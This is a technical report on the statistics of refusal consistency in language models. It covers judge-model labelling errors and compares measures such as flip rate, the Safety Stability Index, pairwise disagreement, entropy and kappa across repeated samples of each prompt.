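A judge makes a systematic error when it mislabels every response of a certain kind. If a model declines a prompt and gives a helpline number in all 20 responses, and the judge always counts the number as partial help, all 20 get the same wrong label. The refusal rate is wrong, but the prompt doesn't flip. Neither correction formula applies, since both assume independent errors.

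In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judge models score the quality of 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores averaged 23 points above those of nine human annotators and correlated with them at only 0.275. The answers came from GPT-2, an old and very weak model, so the size of the gap may not carry over to refusals. The study does show that repeating a judge's scoring can't reveal this kind of error.

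Systematic errors can also hide real flips or create false ones. If the judge counts every hedged answer as a refusal, a model that alternates between refusing and hedging looks perfectly consistent. If the model always refuses but words its refusals in two ways, and the judge labels one of them as compliance, the prompt appears to flip. Kadadekar's human review removed many errors of this second kind.

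### Judges that disagree with themselves

A judge is a language model, so it can give different labels to the same text. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models as judges three times each on identical inputs. One task had two labels and required the judges to decide whether a summary was faithful to its source. Krippendorff's alpha between a judge's own runs on this task was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3 32B. On a harder task, choosing the better of two conversations, the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

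Taking the majority of three runs improved accuracy on the summaries by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also report that turning off random sampling, which makes a judge give the same answer each time, reduced accuracy. The reductions were 0.2 to 0.7 points, and none was larger than one standard deviation between runs, so they are too weak a reason to avoid deterministic judging.

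Hosted judges, like other hosted models, can vary even at temperature 0. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four judges on Google's cloud platform compare a model's answers with reference answers, running each judge ten times at temperature 0 with the model version fixed. On one benchmark, two runs gave different verdicts 0.13% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The least stable judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 9.7%. Ayyagari calls these figures flip rates, but in this report's terms they are pairwise disagreements. They may be too low, because the platform could have returned some stored verdicts instead of judging again.

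Refusals are probably easier to label than quality. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that judges often pick a winner even when their own scores for two answers differ little, and such forced choices are likely to vary. A plain refusal is much less ambiguous. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) reports that three rounds of judging identical outputs gave very similar average safety scores. But an average can stay the same while individual labels change in opposite directions, so this result provides little evidence about false flips.

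Labels also vary with the wording of the judge's instructions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded the safety policy given to four judges of AI agents without changing its meaning. The rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the judges' ordinary variation, and 18% to 43% of all the changes were on unambiguous cases. An evaluator who edits the judge prompt partway through a study should relabel every response.

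### What Larsen's two judges show

Larsen had both Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The two judges gave the same label to 89.1% of the 35,005 responses, with a kappa of 0.62. Kappa is lower largely because many responses were refusals, so the judges would often agree on them by chance.

The Llama judge labelled 2,520 responses as refusals that Claude labelled as partial or full compliance, while the reverse happened only 203 times. Random errors by two equally good judges would be more balanced, so the judges seem to have used different definitions of refusal. This may be partly because the judge prompt that Larsen prints names the three labels but does not define them.

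The difference affects the main result. For the same Llama 3.1 8B responses, the Llama judge gave a flip rate of 32% and Claude gave 27.3%. The Llama judge ran at temperature 0 and Claude at its default of 1.0, so the less random judge found more flips. The boundary a judge uses between labels can evidently affect the flip rate more than the randomness in its labelling does.

Larsen then kept only the responses that both judges had labelled the same way, and the flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen rightly warns against attributing this 9.3-point drop to judge noise. Judges tend to disagree about borderline responses, and an inconsistent model produces more of them. If a model refuses 18 times and gives two hedged answers that the judges disagree about, the filter removes both answers and hides a real flip. Removing responses also leaves each prompt with fewer chances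 to flip.

The filter also keeps any error that both judges make, and such errors may be common. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), three judges compared pairs of answers that human users had also voted on. All three disagreed with the human vote in 15.8% of cases, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. Each case had only one voter, whose choice may have been unusual, so shared judge errors explain an unknown part of the gap.

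Identical responses give a cleaner measure of judge noise. Among the prompts with five identical responses at temperature 0, Claude gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 Llama prompts (0.2%) and 9 of 154 Qwen prompts (5.8%). At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at that temperature were therefore false. The true number is probably higher, because this check can't detect labelling errors when the responses differ.

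Across all temperatures, and with the same settings for both models, Claude as judge gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama responses and 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen responses. If the labels varied between two options, this corresponds to a random error rate of about 0.2% for Llama and 1.8% for Qwen. An evaluator who measures judge noise on one model therefore can't assume it is the same for another, and a comparison between models may partly reflect how hard their responses are to label.

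### A procedure for labelling

1. Define the labels in writing before looking at the results, and put the definitions in the judge prompt with a few borderline examples. Use the same prompt and the same judge version for every response.

2. Run the judge as deterministically as possible. With an open model, this means temperature 0 and batch-invariant kernels. With a hosted model, use temperature 0 if the provider allows it, and expect some variation to remain.

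3. Make the judge return its label in a fixed format. Larsen's software took the first occurrence of "refuse", "partial" or "comply" in the judge's output, so a judge that wrote "the model did not comply" would have recorded a compliance. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of one judge's verdicts were unreadable, mostly because the output ran past its length limit. Enforcing a format reduced this to almost zero. Count unreadable labels and refusals to judge, and have a person label them.

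4. Label identical texts once. If a prompt has several responses that match exactly, send one to the judge and copy its label to the others. This would have removed the nine false flips in Larsen's Qwen results. It doesn't make the label correct, so these texts still belong in the human review.

5. Send a random sample of responses to the judge a second time. If a share r of the labels changes, then r estimates 2e(1 − e), and the corrected disagreement is (observed − r) / (1 − 2r). Suppose 10 of 500 labels change, so that r is 2%. The 95% confidence interval for r runs from about 1.0% to 3.7%, and an observed disagreement of 5% then corresponds to a true value anywhere from 1.5% to 4.1%. A few hundred repeats are enough to show that judge noise matters, but not to remove it precisely.

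6. Have people review the flipped prompts and a random sample of the unflipped ones. A review of flipped prompts alone can only lower the flip rate, because it never finds flips that the judge missed. Suppose 200 of 1,000 prompts flip, and reviewers confirm 150. They also read all the responses to 100 of the 800 unflipped prompts and find real flips in 5. This suggests about 40 missed flips in all, so the corrected flip rate is 19%.

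7. Hide the judge's labels from the reviewers, and have two people label some of the same responses so that their own agreement is known. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of invented code libraries, followed the first half of this advice. One round of human labelling took place without sight of the judge's output. The researchers then re-examined every disagreement with the judge, and the final agreement was 94%. Re-examining only the disagreements can raise that figure but never lower it, so reviewers should also recheck some of the cases where they and the judge agreed, and report the agreement from before any changes.

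## Scoring a single prompt: flips, stability index and pairwise disagreement

Once every response has a label, each prompt can be summarized by the number of responses with each label. In Larsen's study, one request for copyrighted content received 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers in 20 samples. Researchers commonly use four measures to turn such counts into a score: the flip indicator, the Safety Stability Index (SSI), pairwise disagreement and entropy. These measures sometimes rank the same two prompts differently by stability, and most of them depend on the number of samples as well as on the model.

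### The four measures

In the formulas below, N is the number of samples, n_c is the number that received label c, and p_c is the long-run probability of that label. With only two labels, refusal has probability p and compliance has probability 1 − p.

The flip indicator is 1 if the samples have at least two different labels and 0 if they all match. The copyright prompt scores 1. A prompt with 19 refusals and one full answer also scores 1.

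The SSI is the share of samples that carry the majority label:

SSI = (largest n_c) / N

The majority label for the copyright prompt is partial compliance, which 11 of the 20 responses received, so the prompt's SSI is 11/20, or 0.55. The SSI is the chance that a response picked at random from the 20 has the majority label. Larsen found that a single Llama response matched the majority label 92.5% of the time, so that figure is an average SSI.

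Pairwise disagreement, the probability that two samples of the prompt receive different labels, is 2p(1 − p) with two labels and 1 − Σp_c² with any number, where Σ means adding up over the labels. To estimate it, an evaluator counts pairs. Twenty samples form 190 pairs. In the copyright prompt, 1 pair consists of two refusals, 55 of two partial answers and 21 of two full answers, so 77 pairs match. Pairwise agreement is 77/190, or about 0.41, and disagreement is about 0.59. As a formula:

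estimated disagreement = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Other fields use the same count. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) applies it to a model's five attempts to turn a written requirement into a logical formula, and notes that it is identical to the single-item agreement score in Fleiss's method for comparing several human raters.

Entropy measures how widely the samples are spread over the labels, in bits:

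H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

Labels that never occur add nothing to the entropy. Entropy is 0 when every sample has the same label, and it peaks when all labels are equally common, at 1 bit for two labels and 1.58 bits for three. With the observed shares of 0.10, 0.55 and 0.35 in place of the probabilities, the copyright prompt has an entropy of 0.33 + 0.47 + 0.53, or about 1.34 bits. Raising 2 to this power gives about 2.5, so the responses are as spread out as they would be across 2.5 equally common labels.

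The table applies all four measures to the copyright prompt, to two other unstable prompts from Larsen's study and to three invented ones.

| Refusal / partial / full answer | Flips? | SSI | Pairwise disagreement | Entropy (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 / 0 / 0 (invented) | No | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 / 0 / 1 (invented) | Yes | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 10 / 0 / 10 (invented) | Yes | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
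| 2 / 11 / 7 (copyrighted content) | Yes | 0.55 | 0.59 | 1.34 |
| 10 / 7 / 3 (copyrighted passage) | Yes | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| 3 / 9 / 8 (harmful instructions) | Yes | 0.45 | 0.65 | 1.46 |

The flip indicator is the same for the last five rows, although one prompt had only one label that differed from the rest and the others were close to an even split. The SSI ignores how the minority is divided, so it gives 10/0/10 and 10/7/3 the same score. It also rates 10/0/10 as less stable than the copyright prompt, while pairwise disagreement and entropy rate it as more stable. With only two labels, the SSI, pairwise disagreement and entropy all depend on how far the split is from even, and they rank prompts with the same number of samples in the same order.

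### One name for three measures

Published "flip rates" measure different quantities. Larsen uses the term for the share of prompts whose samples don't all match. Ayyagari uses it for pairwise disagreement and calls Larsen's quantity the "waver fraction". *The Coin Flip Judge?* defines the flip rate as the share of samples outside the majority, which is 1 − SSI. The copyright prompt would score 1, 0.59 and 0.45 on these definitions, respectively.

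The share of prompts that flip and the pairwise disagreement can differ widely on the same data. In a pilot study, Ayyagari had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare two models' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each. The verdict changed at least once for 20% of the prompts. For those prompts, two runs disagreed 32.2% of the time, so pairwise disagreement over all 50 was 0.20 × 0.322, or 6.4%. Either figure could be reported as the judge's flip rate.

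Mixing up the definitions also leads to wrong conclusions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports an average flip rate of about 14% and says that roughly one in seven evaluations would change if rerun. But 14% is the chance that a single run departs from the majority. A rerun gives a different verdict if exactly one of the two runs departs from the majority, which is more likely. For a question with two possible verdicts and a 14% minority, the chance that two runs disagree is 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or 24%. With any number of labels, pairwise disagreement is between one and two times 1 − SSI.

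### Flips become more common with more samples

A prompt with two possible labels avoids a flip only if all N samples are refusals or all N are compliances. The chance of a flip is therefore:

1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose a model complies with a prompt 5% of the time, so p is 0.95. The chance of a flip is 14% in 3 samples, 23% in 5, 64% in 20 and over 99% in 100. For the same model, an evaluator who draws 20 samples will report almost three times as many flips on such prompts as one who draws 5. As N grows, the indicator approaches 1 for every prompt whose p isn't exactly 0 or 1, so with a large N it detects inconsistency but doesn't measure how much there is.

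Flip rates from studies with different N are therefore not comparable. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measures instability as the share of 100 texts that received more than one label in 10 runs at a temperature of 1.0. This is a flip rate with N = 10, so comparing it with Larsen's rates for 5 or 20 samples would be misleading even if the tasks were alike. Ayyagari gives the same warning about the waver fraction and compares judges only at equal numbers of runs.

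The number of chances for a conflict can also differ within a study. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked models several paraphrases of each question, using deterministic decoding, and found conflicting answers in up to 47% of the sets. Their automatic checks discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, so sets can differ in size, and a larger set has more chances to contain a conflict. They also report pairwise disagreement, the majority share and entropy, so readers can check a result against measures that respond differently to set size.

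The share of prompts on which a model never fails has the same weakness. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) measured this share for four models. It was lower for all four with up to 100 responses per prompt than with three, so some failures are rare enough to be missed with three samples. The size of the drop depends on how many samples the evaluator took, so it isn't a property of the model.

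An evaluator who has kept the counts can convert a flip rate to a smaller N. For each prompt, they calculate the chance that a random subset of N samples would contain a flip, then average these chances over the prompts. The result is the flip rate that the same study would have expected with the smaller N. For example, if a prompt has 19 refusals and one full answer, a subset of 5 flips only if it includes the full answer, which happens 25% of the time. Converting to a larger N requires assumptions, because 5 matching labels don't show whether p is 1 or 0.95.

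When N = 2, the chance of a flip is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², which equals 2p(1 − p). This is the pairwise disagreement, which is comparable between studies because N is always 2.

### Why a small sample inflates the SSI

If a model refuses a prompt exactly half the time, its true majority share is 0.5, but three samples can't give an SSI that low. They either all match, with probability 25% and an SSI of 1, or split two to one, with an SSI of 0.67. The expected SSI is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.67, or 0.75. It falls to 0.69 with 5 samples and is still 0.59 with 20.

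The bias arises because the evaluator picks the majority label after seeing the samples. Whichever label came up more often becomes the majority, so chance pushes the score up on average. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that, for any number of labels, the expected share of the leading answer is above its true probability at every finite sample size, unless that probability is 1.

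| Samples | Chance of a flip if the model complies 5% of the time | Expected SSI at p = 0.5 | Expected pairwise disagreement at p = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 14% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The inflation is much smaller for lopsided prompts. If p is 0.9, the expected SSI is 0.91 with 3 samples and almost exactly 0.90 with 20. Because a small sample inflates the SSI most for the least stable prompts, it makes them look more like the stable ones. The true gap in SSI between a prompt with p at 0.9 and one with p at 0.5 is 0.40, but with 3 samples the expected gap is only 0.16.

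This affects comparisons between Larsen's own figures. Averaged over prompts, Llama's SSI was 0.985, 0.961, 0.948 and 0.926 at the four temperatures, with 5 samples at each, and 0.944 over all 20 samples. The pooled figure is below the 0.955 average of the four separate figures, but the gap needn't come from changes in behaviour between temperatures. Each group of five samples has its own majority label, while the pool uses one label for all four groups. A prompt's pooled SSI therefore can't exceed the average of its four separate SSIs, and for unstable prompts it will usually be lower even if temperature has no effect.

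The lowest possible SSI depends on the number of labels. The most common label must account for at least half the samples when there are two labels, and at least a third when there are three. With 20 samples and three labels, the minimum is 0.35 because 20 doesn't divide evenly by three. An SSI of 0.55 is therefore close to the minimum with two labels but not with three. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports a question with a flip rate of 56%, or an SSI of 0.44, and describes the verdict as worse than an even split. The score could fall below 0.5 only because the judges could also declare a tie.

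Merging two labels can raise the SSI but never lower it, because the largest group either stays the same or grows. If partial answers count as compliance, the copyright prompt has 18 compliances and 2 refusals, and its SSI rises from 0.55 to 0.90. If they count as refusals, it has 13 refusals and 7 compliances, and its SSI is 0.65. Larsen's average over the four models rose from 0.946 with three labels to 0.968 and 0.976 under the two mergers. An SSI is hard to interpret without the number of labels and samples.

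### Why pairwise disagreement is a better estimate

The pair-counting formula has no such bias. Take the prompt with p = 0.5 again, where the true disagreement is 0.5. All three samples match 25% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0. The other 75% of the time they split two to one, so two of the three pairs disagree and the estimate is 2/3. The average estimate is 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* recommends the pairwise count for this reason.

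Putting the observed shares straight into 1 − Σp_c² gives only (N − 1)/N times the correct pairwise disagreement, because it includes pairs in which a sample is compared with itself, and these always match. The error is small for the copyright prompt, where the result is 0.565 instead of 0.595, but with 3 samples the result is a third too low.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. With three samples and two labels, the estimate for a prompt can only be 0 or 0.67, and neither is right when the true value is 0.5. These errors cancel when the evaluator averages over many prompts, but the bias in the SSI does not. An estimate can even exceed the highest possible true value, which is 0.5 for two labels. In the 10/0/10 row above, for example, it is 0.53. Evaluators shouldn't trim such values to 0.5, because that would reintroduce bias.

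The formula also assumes that samples are independent. Population geneticists use the same formula to estimate gene diversity, the chance that two randomly chosen copies of a gene differ. *An Unbiased Estimator of Gene Diversity with Improved Variance* derives how far the estimate falls below the true value when the sampled individuals are related and so tend to carry the same variants. Repeated responses at temperature 0 from one session cause the same error. If the labels of any two responses have correlation r, the expected estimate is (1 − r) times the true disagreement. Comparing only responses from different sessions avoids the problem, provided the sessions are independent.

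Pairwise disagreement can be converted to a majority share. With two labels, a disagreement of d corresponds to a majority share of (1 + √(1 − 2d))/2, so a disagreement of 0.18 means a 90% majority. With three labels, the conversion gives a range of majority shares, because the two minority labels can split the remainder evenly or unevenly. The copyright prompt's agreement of 0.41 is compatible with a majority share of about 44% to 55%.

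Like the SSI, entropy makes a prompt look more stable than it is when samples are small. At p = 0.5 the true entropy is 1 bit, but the expected estimate is 0.69 bits with 3 samples and 0.83 with 5. Entropy is more sensitive to rare labels than pairwise disagreement is. A prompt with 5% compliance has 29% of the maximum two-label entropy but 19% of the maximum disagreement. This may be useful when rare answers are the main concern, but most readers will find "two users would get different decisions 9.5% of the time" easier to understand than "0.29 bits".

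### Larsen's cut-off for an unstable prompt

Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its SSI is below 0.8, which means that fewer than 16 of its 20 samples have the majority label. He describes this cut-off as "somewhat arbitrary" and repeats the count of unstable prompts with four other cut-offs. The last column of the table gives his flip rate, which is the share of prompts that would be unstable with a cut-off of 1.

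| Share of prompts that count as unstable | SSI below 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | Any flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.3% | 5.8% | 6.7% | 7.4% | 9.1% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 12.9% | 17.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.6% | 10.0% | 11.8% | 14.5% | 17.8% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.2% | 9.7% | 12.0% | 15.6% | 18.9% | 26.3% |

Gemma has the lowest share of prompts below the cut-off at every cut-off tested, but other results depend on which one is used. Llama's share almost triples between 0.70 and 0.90, and the two Qwen models swap places between 0.75 and 0.80. When Llama 3.1 70B replaced Claude as the judge, 14.3% of Llama's prompts fell below 0.80, a larger change than moving the cut-off to 0.85 would make.

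The gap between the last two columns consists of prompts where only one or two of the 20 labels differed from the majority. They make up about half of Gemma's flips and 28% of Qwen 2.5's. A stray judge error could most easily create flips of this kind, so it is useful to look at a cut-off as well as the flip rate.

On the other hand, 0.8 is a lenient standard for dangerous requests. A prompt with 16 refusals and 4 full answers counts as stable. If its true refusal probability is 0.8, someone who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one answer.

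Any cut-off also misclassifies some prompts by chance. With 20 samples and two labels, a prompt with a true majority share of 0.75 reaches 16 matching labels 41% of the time and passes as stable, while one with a true share of 0.85 falls short 17% of the time. A cut-off chosen for one N does not carry over to another. With five samples, the only possible scores are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, so cut-offs of 0.85 and 0.90 would both count every flipped prompt as unstable.

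Yamaguchi and colleagues set a comparable threshold on a different scale. They measured the standard deviation of each prompt's compliance scores, and one of their criteria for a "high-variance" prompt was a standard deviation of at least 0.43. If every score were either 0 or 1, the standard deviation would be √(p(1 − p)), and the pairwise disagreement would be twice its square. Their threshold would then require a disagreement of at least 0.37, or a majority share of at most about 75%. This is somewhat stricter than Larsen's threshold for calling a prompt unstable, although the conversion is approximate because some scores fall between 0 and 1.

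### A correlation built into the index

Larsen compared each prompt's SSI with its compliance rate, the share of its 20 responses that were full answers. Within each model, prompts with higher compliance rates tended to have lower SSIs. The rank correlations, which compare the order of the prompts on the two measures, ranged from −0.47 to −0.70. Larsen concludes that models "waver" more on borderline requests.

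The SSI formula would produce most of this pattern whatever the reason for the inconsistency. Suppose there are only two labels and the model usually refuses. The majority label is then refusal, so the SSI is the refusal rate, which is 1 minus the compliance rate. A prompt with no compliances scores 1.00, one with a single compliance scores 0.95 and one with four scores 0.80. The correlation between SSI and compliance rate among such prompts is therefore exactly −1.

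When a prompt gets more compliances than refusals, the SSI equals the compliance rate and so rises with it. A plot of SSI against compliance rate for all possible prompts is therefore V-shaped. Larsen's models refused between 78.5% and 92.5% of the time, which puts most of their prompts on the side where the SSI falls as compliance rises. A model that usually answered the same prompts would show a positive correlation, even if its decisions were just as variable. Prompts on the rising side weaken the negative correlation in Larsen's data, as do partial answers, which can lower the SSI without raising the compliance rate.

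Calculating the compliance rate from half the samples and the SSI from the other half wouldn't solve the problem, because both halves reflect the same underlying probabilities. A test needs a measure of how borderline a request is that doesn't come from the model's responses, such as ratings by people who haven't seen them. Larsen has some evidence of this kind, in that prompts containing words such as "hack" or "bomb" had slightly higher SSIs, with a correlation of 0.18. This supports the idea that models are steadier on plainly harmful requests, but far more weakly than the headline correlations suggest. The true link may well be stronger, since keywords are a crude guide to harm.

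### Which measure to use

| Question | Measure |
| --- | --- |
| Did the decision ever change in N tries? | Flip indicator, reported with N |
| How often does a single response match the usual decision? | SSI, reported with N and the number of labels |
| How often would two users get different decisions? | Pairwise disagreement |
| How widely do responses spread over three or more labels? | Entropy, reported with N |
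| How often does the model refuse? | The refusal probability p |

For most purposes, pairwise disagreement is the best single score of inconsistency because it is easy to interpret and doesn't drift with the number of samples. The flip indicator is useful for finding prompts to examine more closely, and the SSI is easy to explain to someone who wants to know how far to trust a one-response benchmark.

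None of these scores can replace p, because swapping the labels leaves them all unchanged. A prompt with 18 refusals and 2 full answers flips and has an SSI of 0.90, a disagreement of 0.19 and an entropy of 0.47 bits. A prompt with 2 refusals and 18 full answers gets the same four scores. The first result is much better if the request is harmful, and the second if it is harmless. The scores also treat all differences between labels alike, so ten refusals and ten partial answers get the same scores as ten refusals and ten full answers.

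Harm in use depends on whether a model's responses are mostly refusals or mostly failures. Broadwater estimates a failure probability and multiplies it by the number of queries to predict how many failures a deployed model would produce. At temperature 0, and counting harmful or non-refusing responses as failures, Gemma 3N E4B failed 19.5% of the time on 90 test prompts and GPT-OSS 20B failed 1.7% of the time. If real requests resemble the test prompts, that is about 19,500 and 1,700 failures per 100,000 queries. A symmetric score can't be used for this calculation because it is the same for a failure probability of 19.5% as for one of 80.5%.

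The simplest safeguard is to publish the count of each label for every prompt at each temperature. Other researchers can use those counts to calculate all of the measures, including p under either treatment of partial answers, and to recalculate a flip rate for the smaller N of their own study.

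## Scoring a whole model: average consistency, kappa and the spread of refusal probabilities

Someone choosing between two models needs one score for each model, not one for each of several hundred prompts. The usual approach is to average the prompt scores. The average depends on the model, the prompts in the benchmark and how often the model refuses overall, so two models can get the same average for very different reasons.

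### From prompt scores to a model score

The average of the flip indicator is the flip rate, and the average of the SSI is the mean SSI. Counting the prompts whose SSI falls below a cut-off gives the share of unstable prompts. Decision consistency, written C here, is the probability that two independent samples of a prompt receive the same label, averaged over prompts:

C = average of p² + (1 − p)²

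*A Bootstrap Procedure for Estimating Decision Consistency for Single-Administration Complex Assessments* (Brennan and Wan, 2004) uses the same formula for pass/fail exams, where p is a person's probability of passing. C equals 1 minus the average pairwise disagreement, so the pair count gives an unbiased estimate of C at any number of samples.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) puts almost the same quantity on a different scale. Its measure, outcome consistency, is the average of (2p − 1)², which equals 2C − 1. It is 0 if every decision is a coin toss and 1 if no decision ever varies. The paper calculates it from observed shares, which inflates it in small samples. With five runs per task, a model that tossed a coin every time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

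The measures can rank models differently. In Larsen's study, Qwen 2.5 had a slightly lower flip rate than Llama 3.1 but a larger share of unstable prompts and a lower mean SSI (0.938 versus 0.944), because the prompts that did flip were closer to an even split than Llama's.

### Why easy prompts raise every average

Most models always refuse a request for bomb-making instructions and always answer a request for a bread recipe. Each such prompt adds a perfect consistency score to the average, so an evaluator can make a model look more consistent by adding obvious cases.

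Larsen sorted his prompts into topics by keyword and found that mean SSI varied widely. It was 0.990 for 15 requests about self-harm and 0.568 for 112 requests involving copyright. With no change in the model, mean SSI would be 0.78 on a benchmark with equal numbers of the two and 0.94 on one with seven self-harm requests for every copyright request. The topic figures are rough, though, since they imply about 132 unstable prompts in copyright, hacking and misinformation alone, and the highest total Larsen reports for any model is about 125.

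Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, sampled GPT-4o mini repeatedly on the 100 harmful prompts of JailbreakBench, another standard test set. They estimate that the model refuses most of these prompts with a probability above 0.95. They also estimate a 90% probability that the model refuses at least one prompt less than 2% of the time. Such a prompt would raise the model's consistency score, because the model answers it almost every time.

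Evaluators should report results separately for clearly harmful, borderline and harmless prompts. People should sort the prompts into these groups before seeing any responses, because sorting them by how often the model refuses would put the unstable prompts in the borderline group by definition. The refusal rate matters most for clearly harmful prompts, and the compliance rate matters most for harmless ones. Consistency is most informative for borderline prompts, where either decision may be defensible but users should still get the same one.

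### Correcting for the overall refusal rate

A model that refuses every prompt with probability 0.99 gives matching decisions 98% of the time, even though its rare compliances fall on prompts at random. Kappa removes the agreement that the overall refusal rate would produce by itself. If P is that rate, two responses to different, randomly chosen prompts match with probability P² + (1 − P)². Kappa is the agreement above this chance level, as a share of the most that is possible:

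kappa = (C − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Classification Consistency and Accuracy Under the Compound Multinomial Model* (Lee, 2005) gives this formula for any number of categories. With two labels, the formula has a simple interpretation in terms of variance.

Score each refusal as 1 and each compliance as 0. The variance of a response to a randomly chosen prompt is P(1 − P), and it has two parts. Prompts differ in their refusal probabilities, and responses to the same prompt differ by chance. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, use the same split, known as the law of total variance, for AI agents that attempt each task several times:

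P(1 − P) = Var(p) + average of p(1 − p)

Var(p) is the variance of the refusal probabilities between prompts, and the last term is the average variance within them. Decision consistency is 1 minus twice the variance within prompts, and chance agreement is 1 minus twice the total variance. Putting both into the formula for kappa leaves:

kappa = Var(p) / [P(1 − P)]

Kappa is therefore the share of the total variance that lies between prompts. Models A and B from the opening section both refuse 90% of the time, so both have a total variance of 0.09. Model A always refuses 90 of the prompts and never refuses the other 10, so all of its variance is between prompts and its kappa is 1. Model B has the same refusal probability for every prompt, so its kappa is 0.

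Kappa can also be used to calculate how likely a model is to comply repeatedly with the same prompt. If a model has just answered a randomly sampled prompt, the probability that it answers that prompt again is (1 − P) + kappa × P. This is 100% for Model A and 10% for Model B.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) applies this share of variance, also called the intraclass correlation, to AI agents. It compares two evaluations in which an agent answers 73% of questions correctly, with intraclass correlations of 0.66 and 0.30. By the identity above, two runs on the same question would disagree about 13% of the time in the first evaluation and 28% in the second.

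### Estimating kappa without inflating it

The variance of the observed refusal shares is a poor estimate of Var(p). As Milletarì and Kundu point out, observed rates differ between tasks partly because each comes from a limited number of runs. With five samples per prompt, Model B's observed shares would have a variance of about 0.018. Dividing by 0.09 gives a kappa of 0.2 when the true value is 0. A better estimate uses the pair counts:

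kappa = 1 − average pairwise disagreement / [2P(1 − P)]

Larsen doesn't report kappa between samples of the same prompt, but his published averages put bounds on it. Pairwise disagreement lies between 1 − SSI and 2(1 − SSI), apart from a small adjustment for the 20 samples, and the label frequencies determine the chance agreement. The ranges below use his three labels and pool all four temperatures.

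| Model | Refusal rate | Mean SSI | Possible range of kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 0.965 | 0.79 to 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.944 | 0.64 to 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 0.938 | 0.57 to 0.80 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 0.938 | 0.07 to 0.53 |

The two Qwen models have the same mean SSI, but Qwen 3 has the lower kappa for any true values within these ranges. It refused most often, and its partial and full answers were scattered over many prompts, somewhat like Model B's. Gemma gave more partial and full answers, but mostly on the same prompts, more like Model A. The mean SSI and the refusal rate show this difference only when combined.

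### The dispute over kappa

Specialists in educational testing have argued about kappa since the 1970s, mainly because it can be low when raw agreement is high. Wolkowitz and Smith (2024), in *A Practical Comparison of Decision Consistency Estimates*, give an example with 100 people who take an exam twice and don't remember the first attempt. Ninety pass both times, five fail both times, two pass and then fail, and three fail and then pass, so the decisions match for 95%. Chance agreement is 0.92 × 0.93 + 0.08 × 0.07, or about 86%, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or about 0.64. Wolkowitz and Smith call this a paradox and say it is one reason that licensing exams rarely, if ever, use kappa.

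The low value is still informative. Of the eight people who failed the first time, only five failed again. If these people were prompts and a fail meant a harmful answer, a developer who listed the eight failures from one run would find that three were gone in the next run and two new ones had appeared. The 95% figure barely reflects this change because the 90 easy passes dominate it.

More seriously, kappa depends on how much the prompts differ from each other. If a model refuses every prompt in a harmful set with probability 0.99, kappa is 0, although users almost always get the same decision. Mustahsan and colleagues note that a low intraclass correlation can mean either an inconsistent agent or a set of tasks that are too alike in difficulty. Hambleton and Novick rejected correlation as a measure for mastery tests because of this weakness. Kappa has the same weakness because, with two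 labels, it equals the correlation between two samples of the same prompt.

Results from Mustahsan and colleagues show how this can mislead. On the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, GPT-4o with web search answered 6.6% of questions correctly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.304. GPT-5 with web search reached 44.2% and 0.629, and Mustahsan and colleagues describe it as more consistent. But the same figures imply that two runs of GPT-4o agreed about 91% of the time, compared with about 82% for GPT-5. GPT-4o's runs mostly agreed because it failed nearly every question. Whether GPT-5 succeeded depended more on the question, but its result on any one question was harder to predict.

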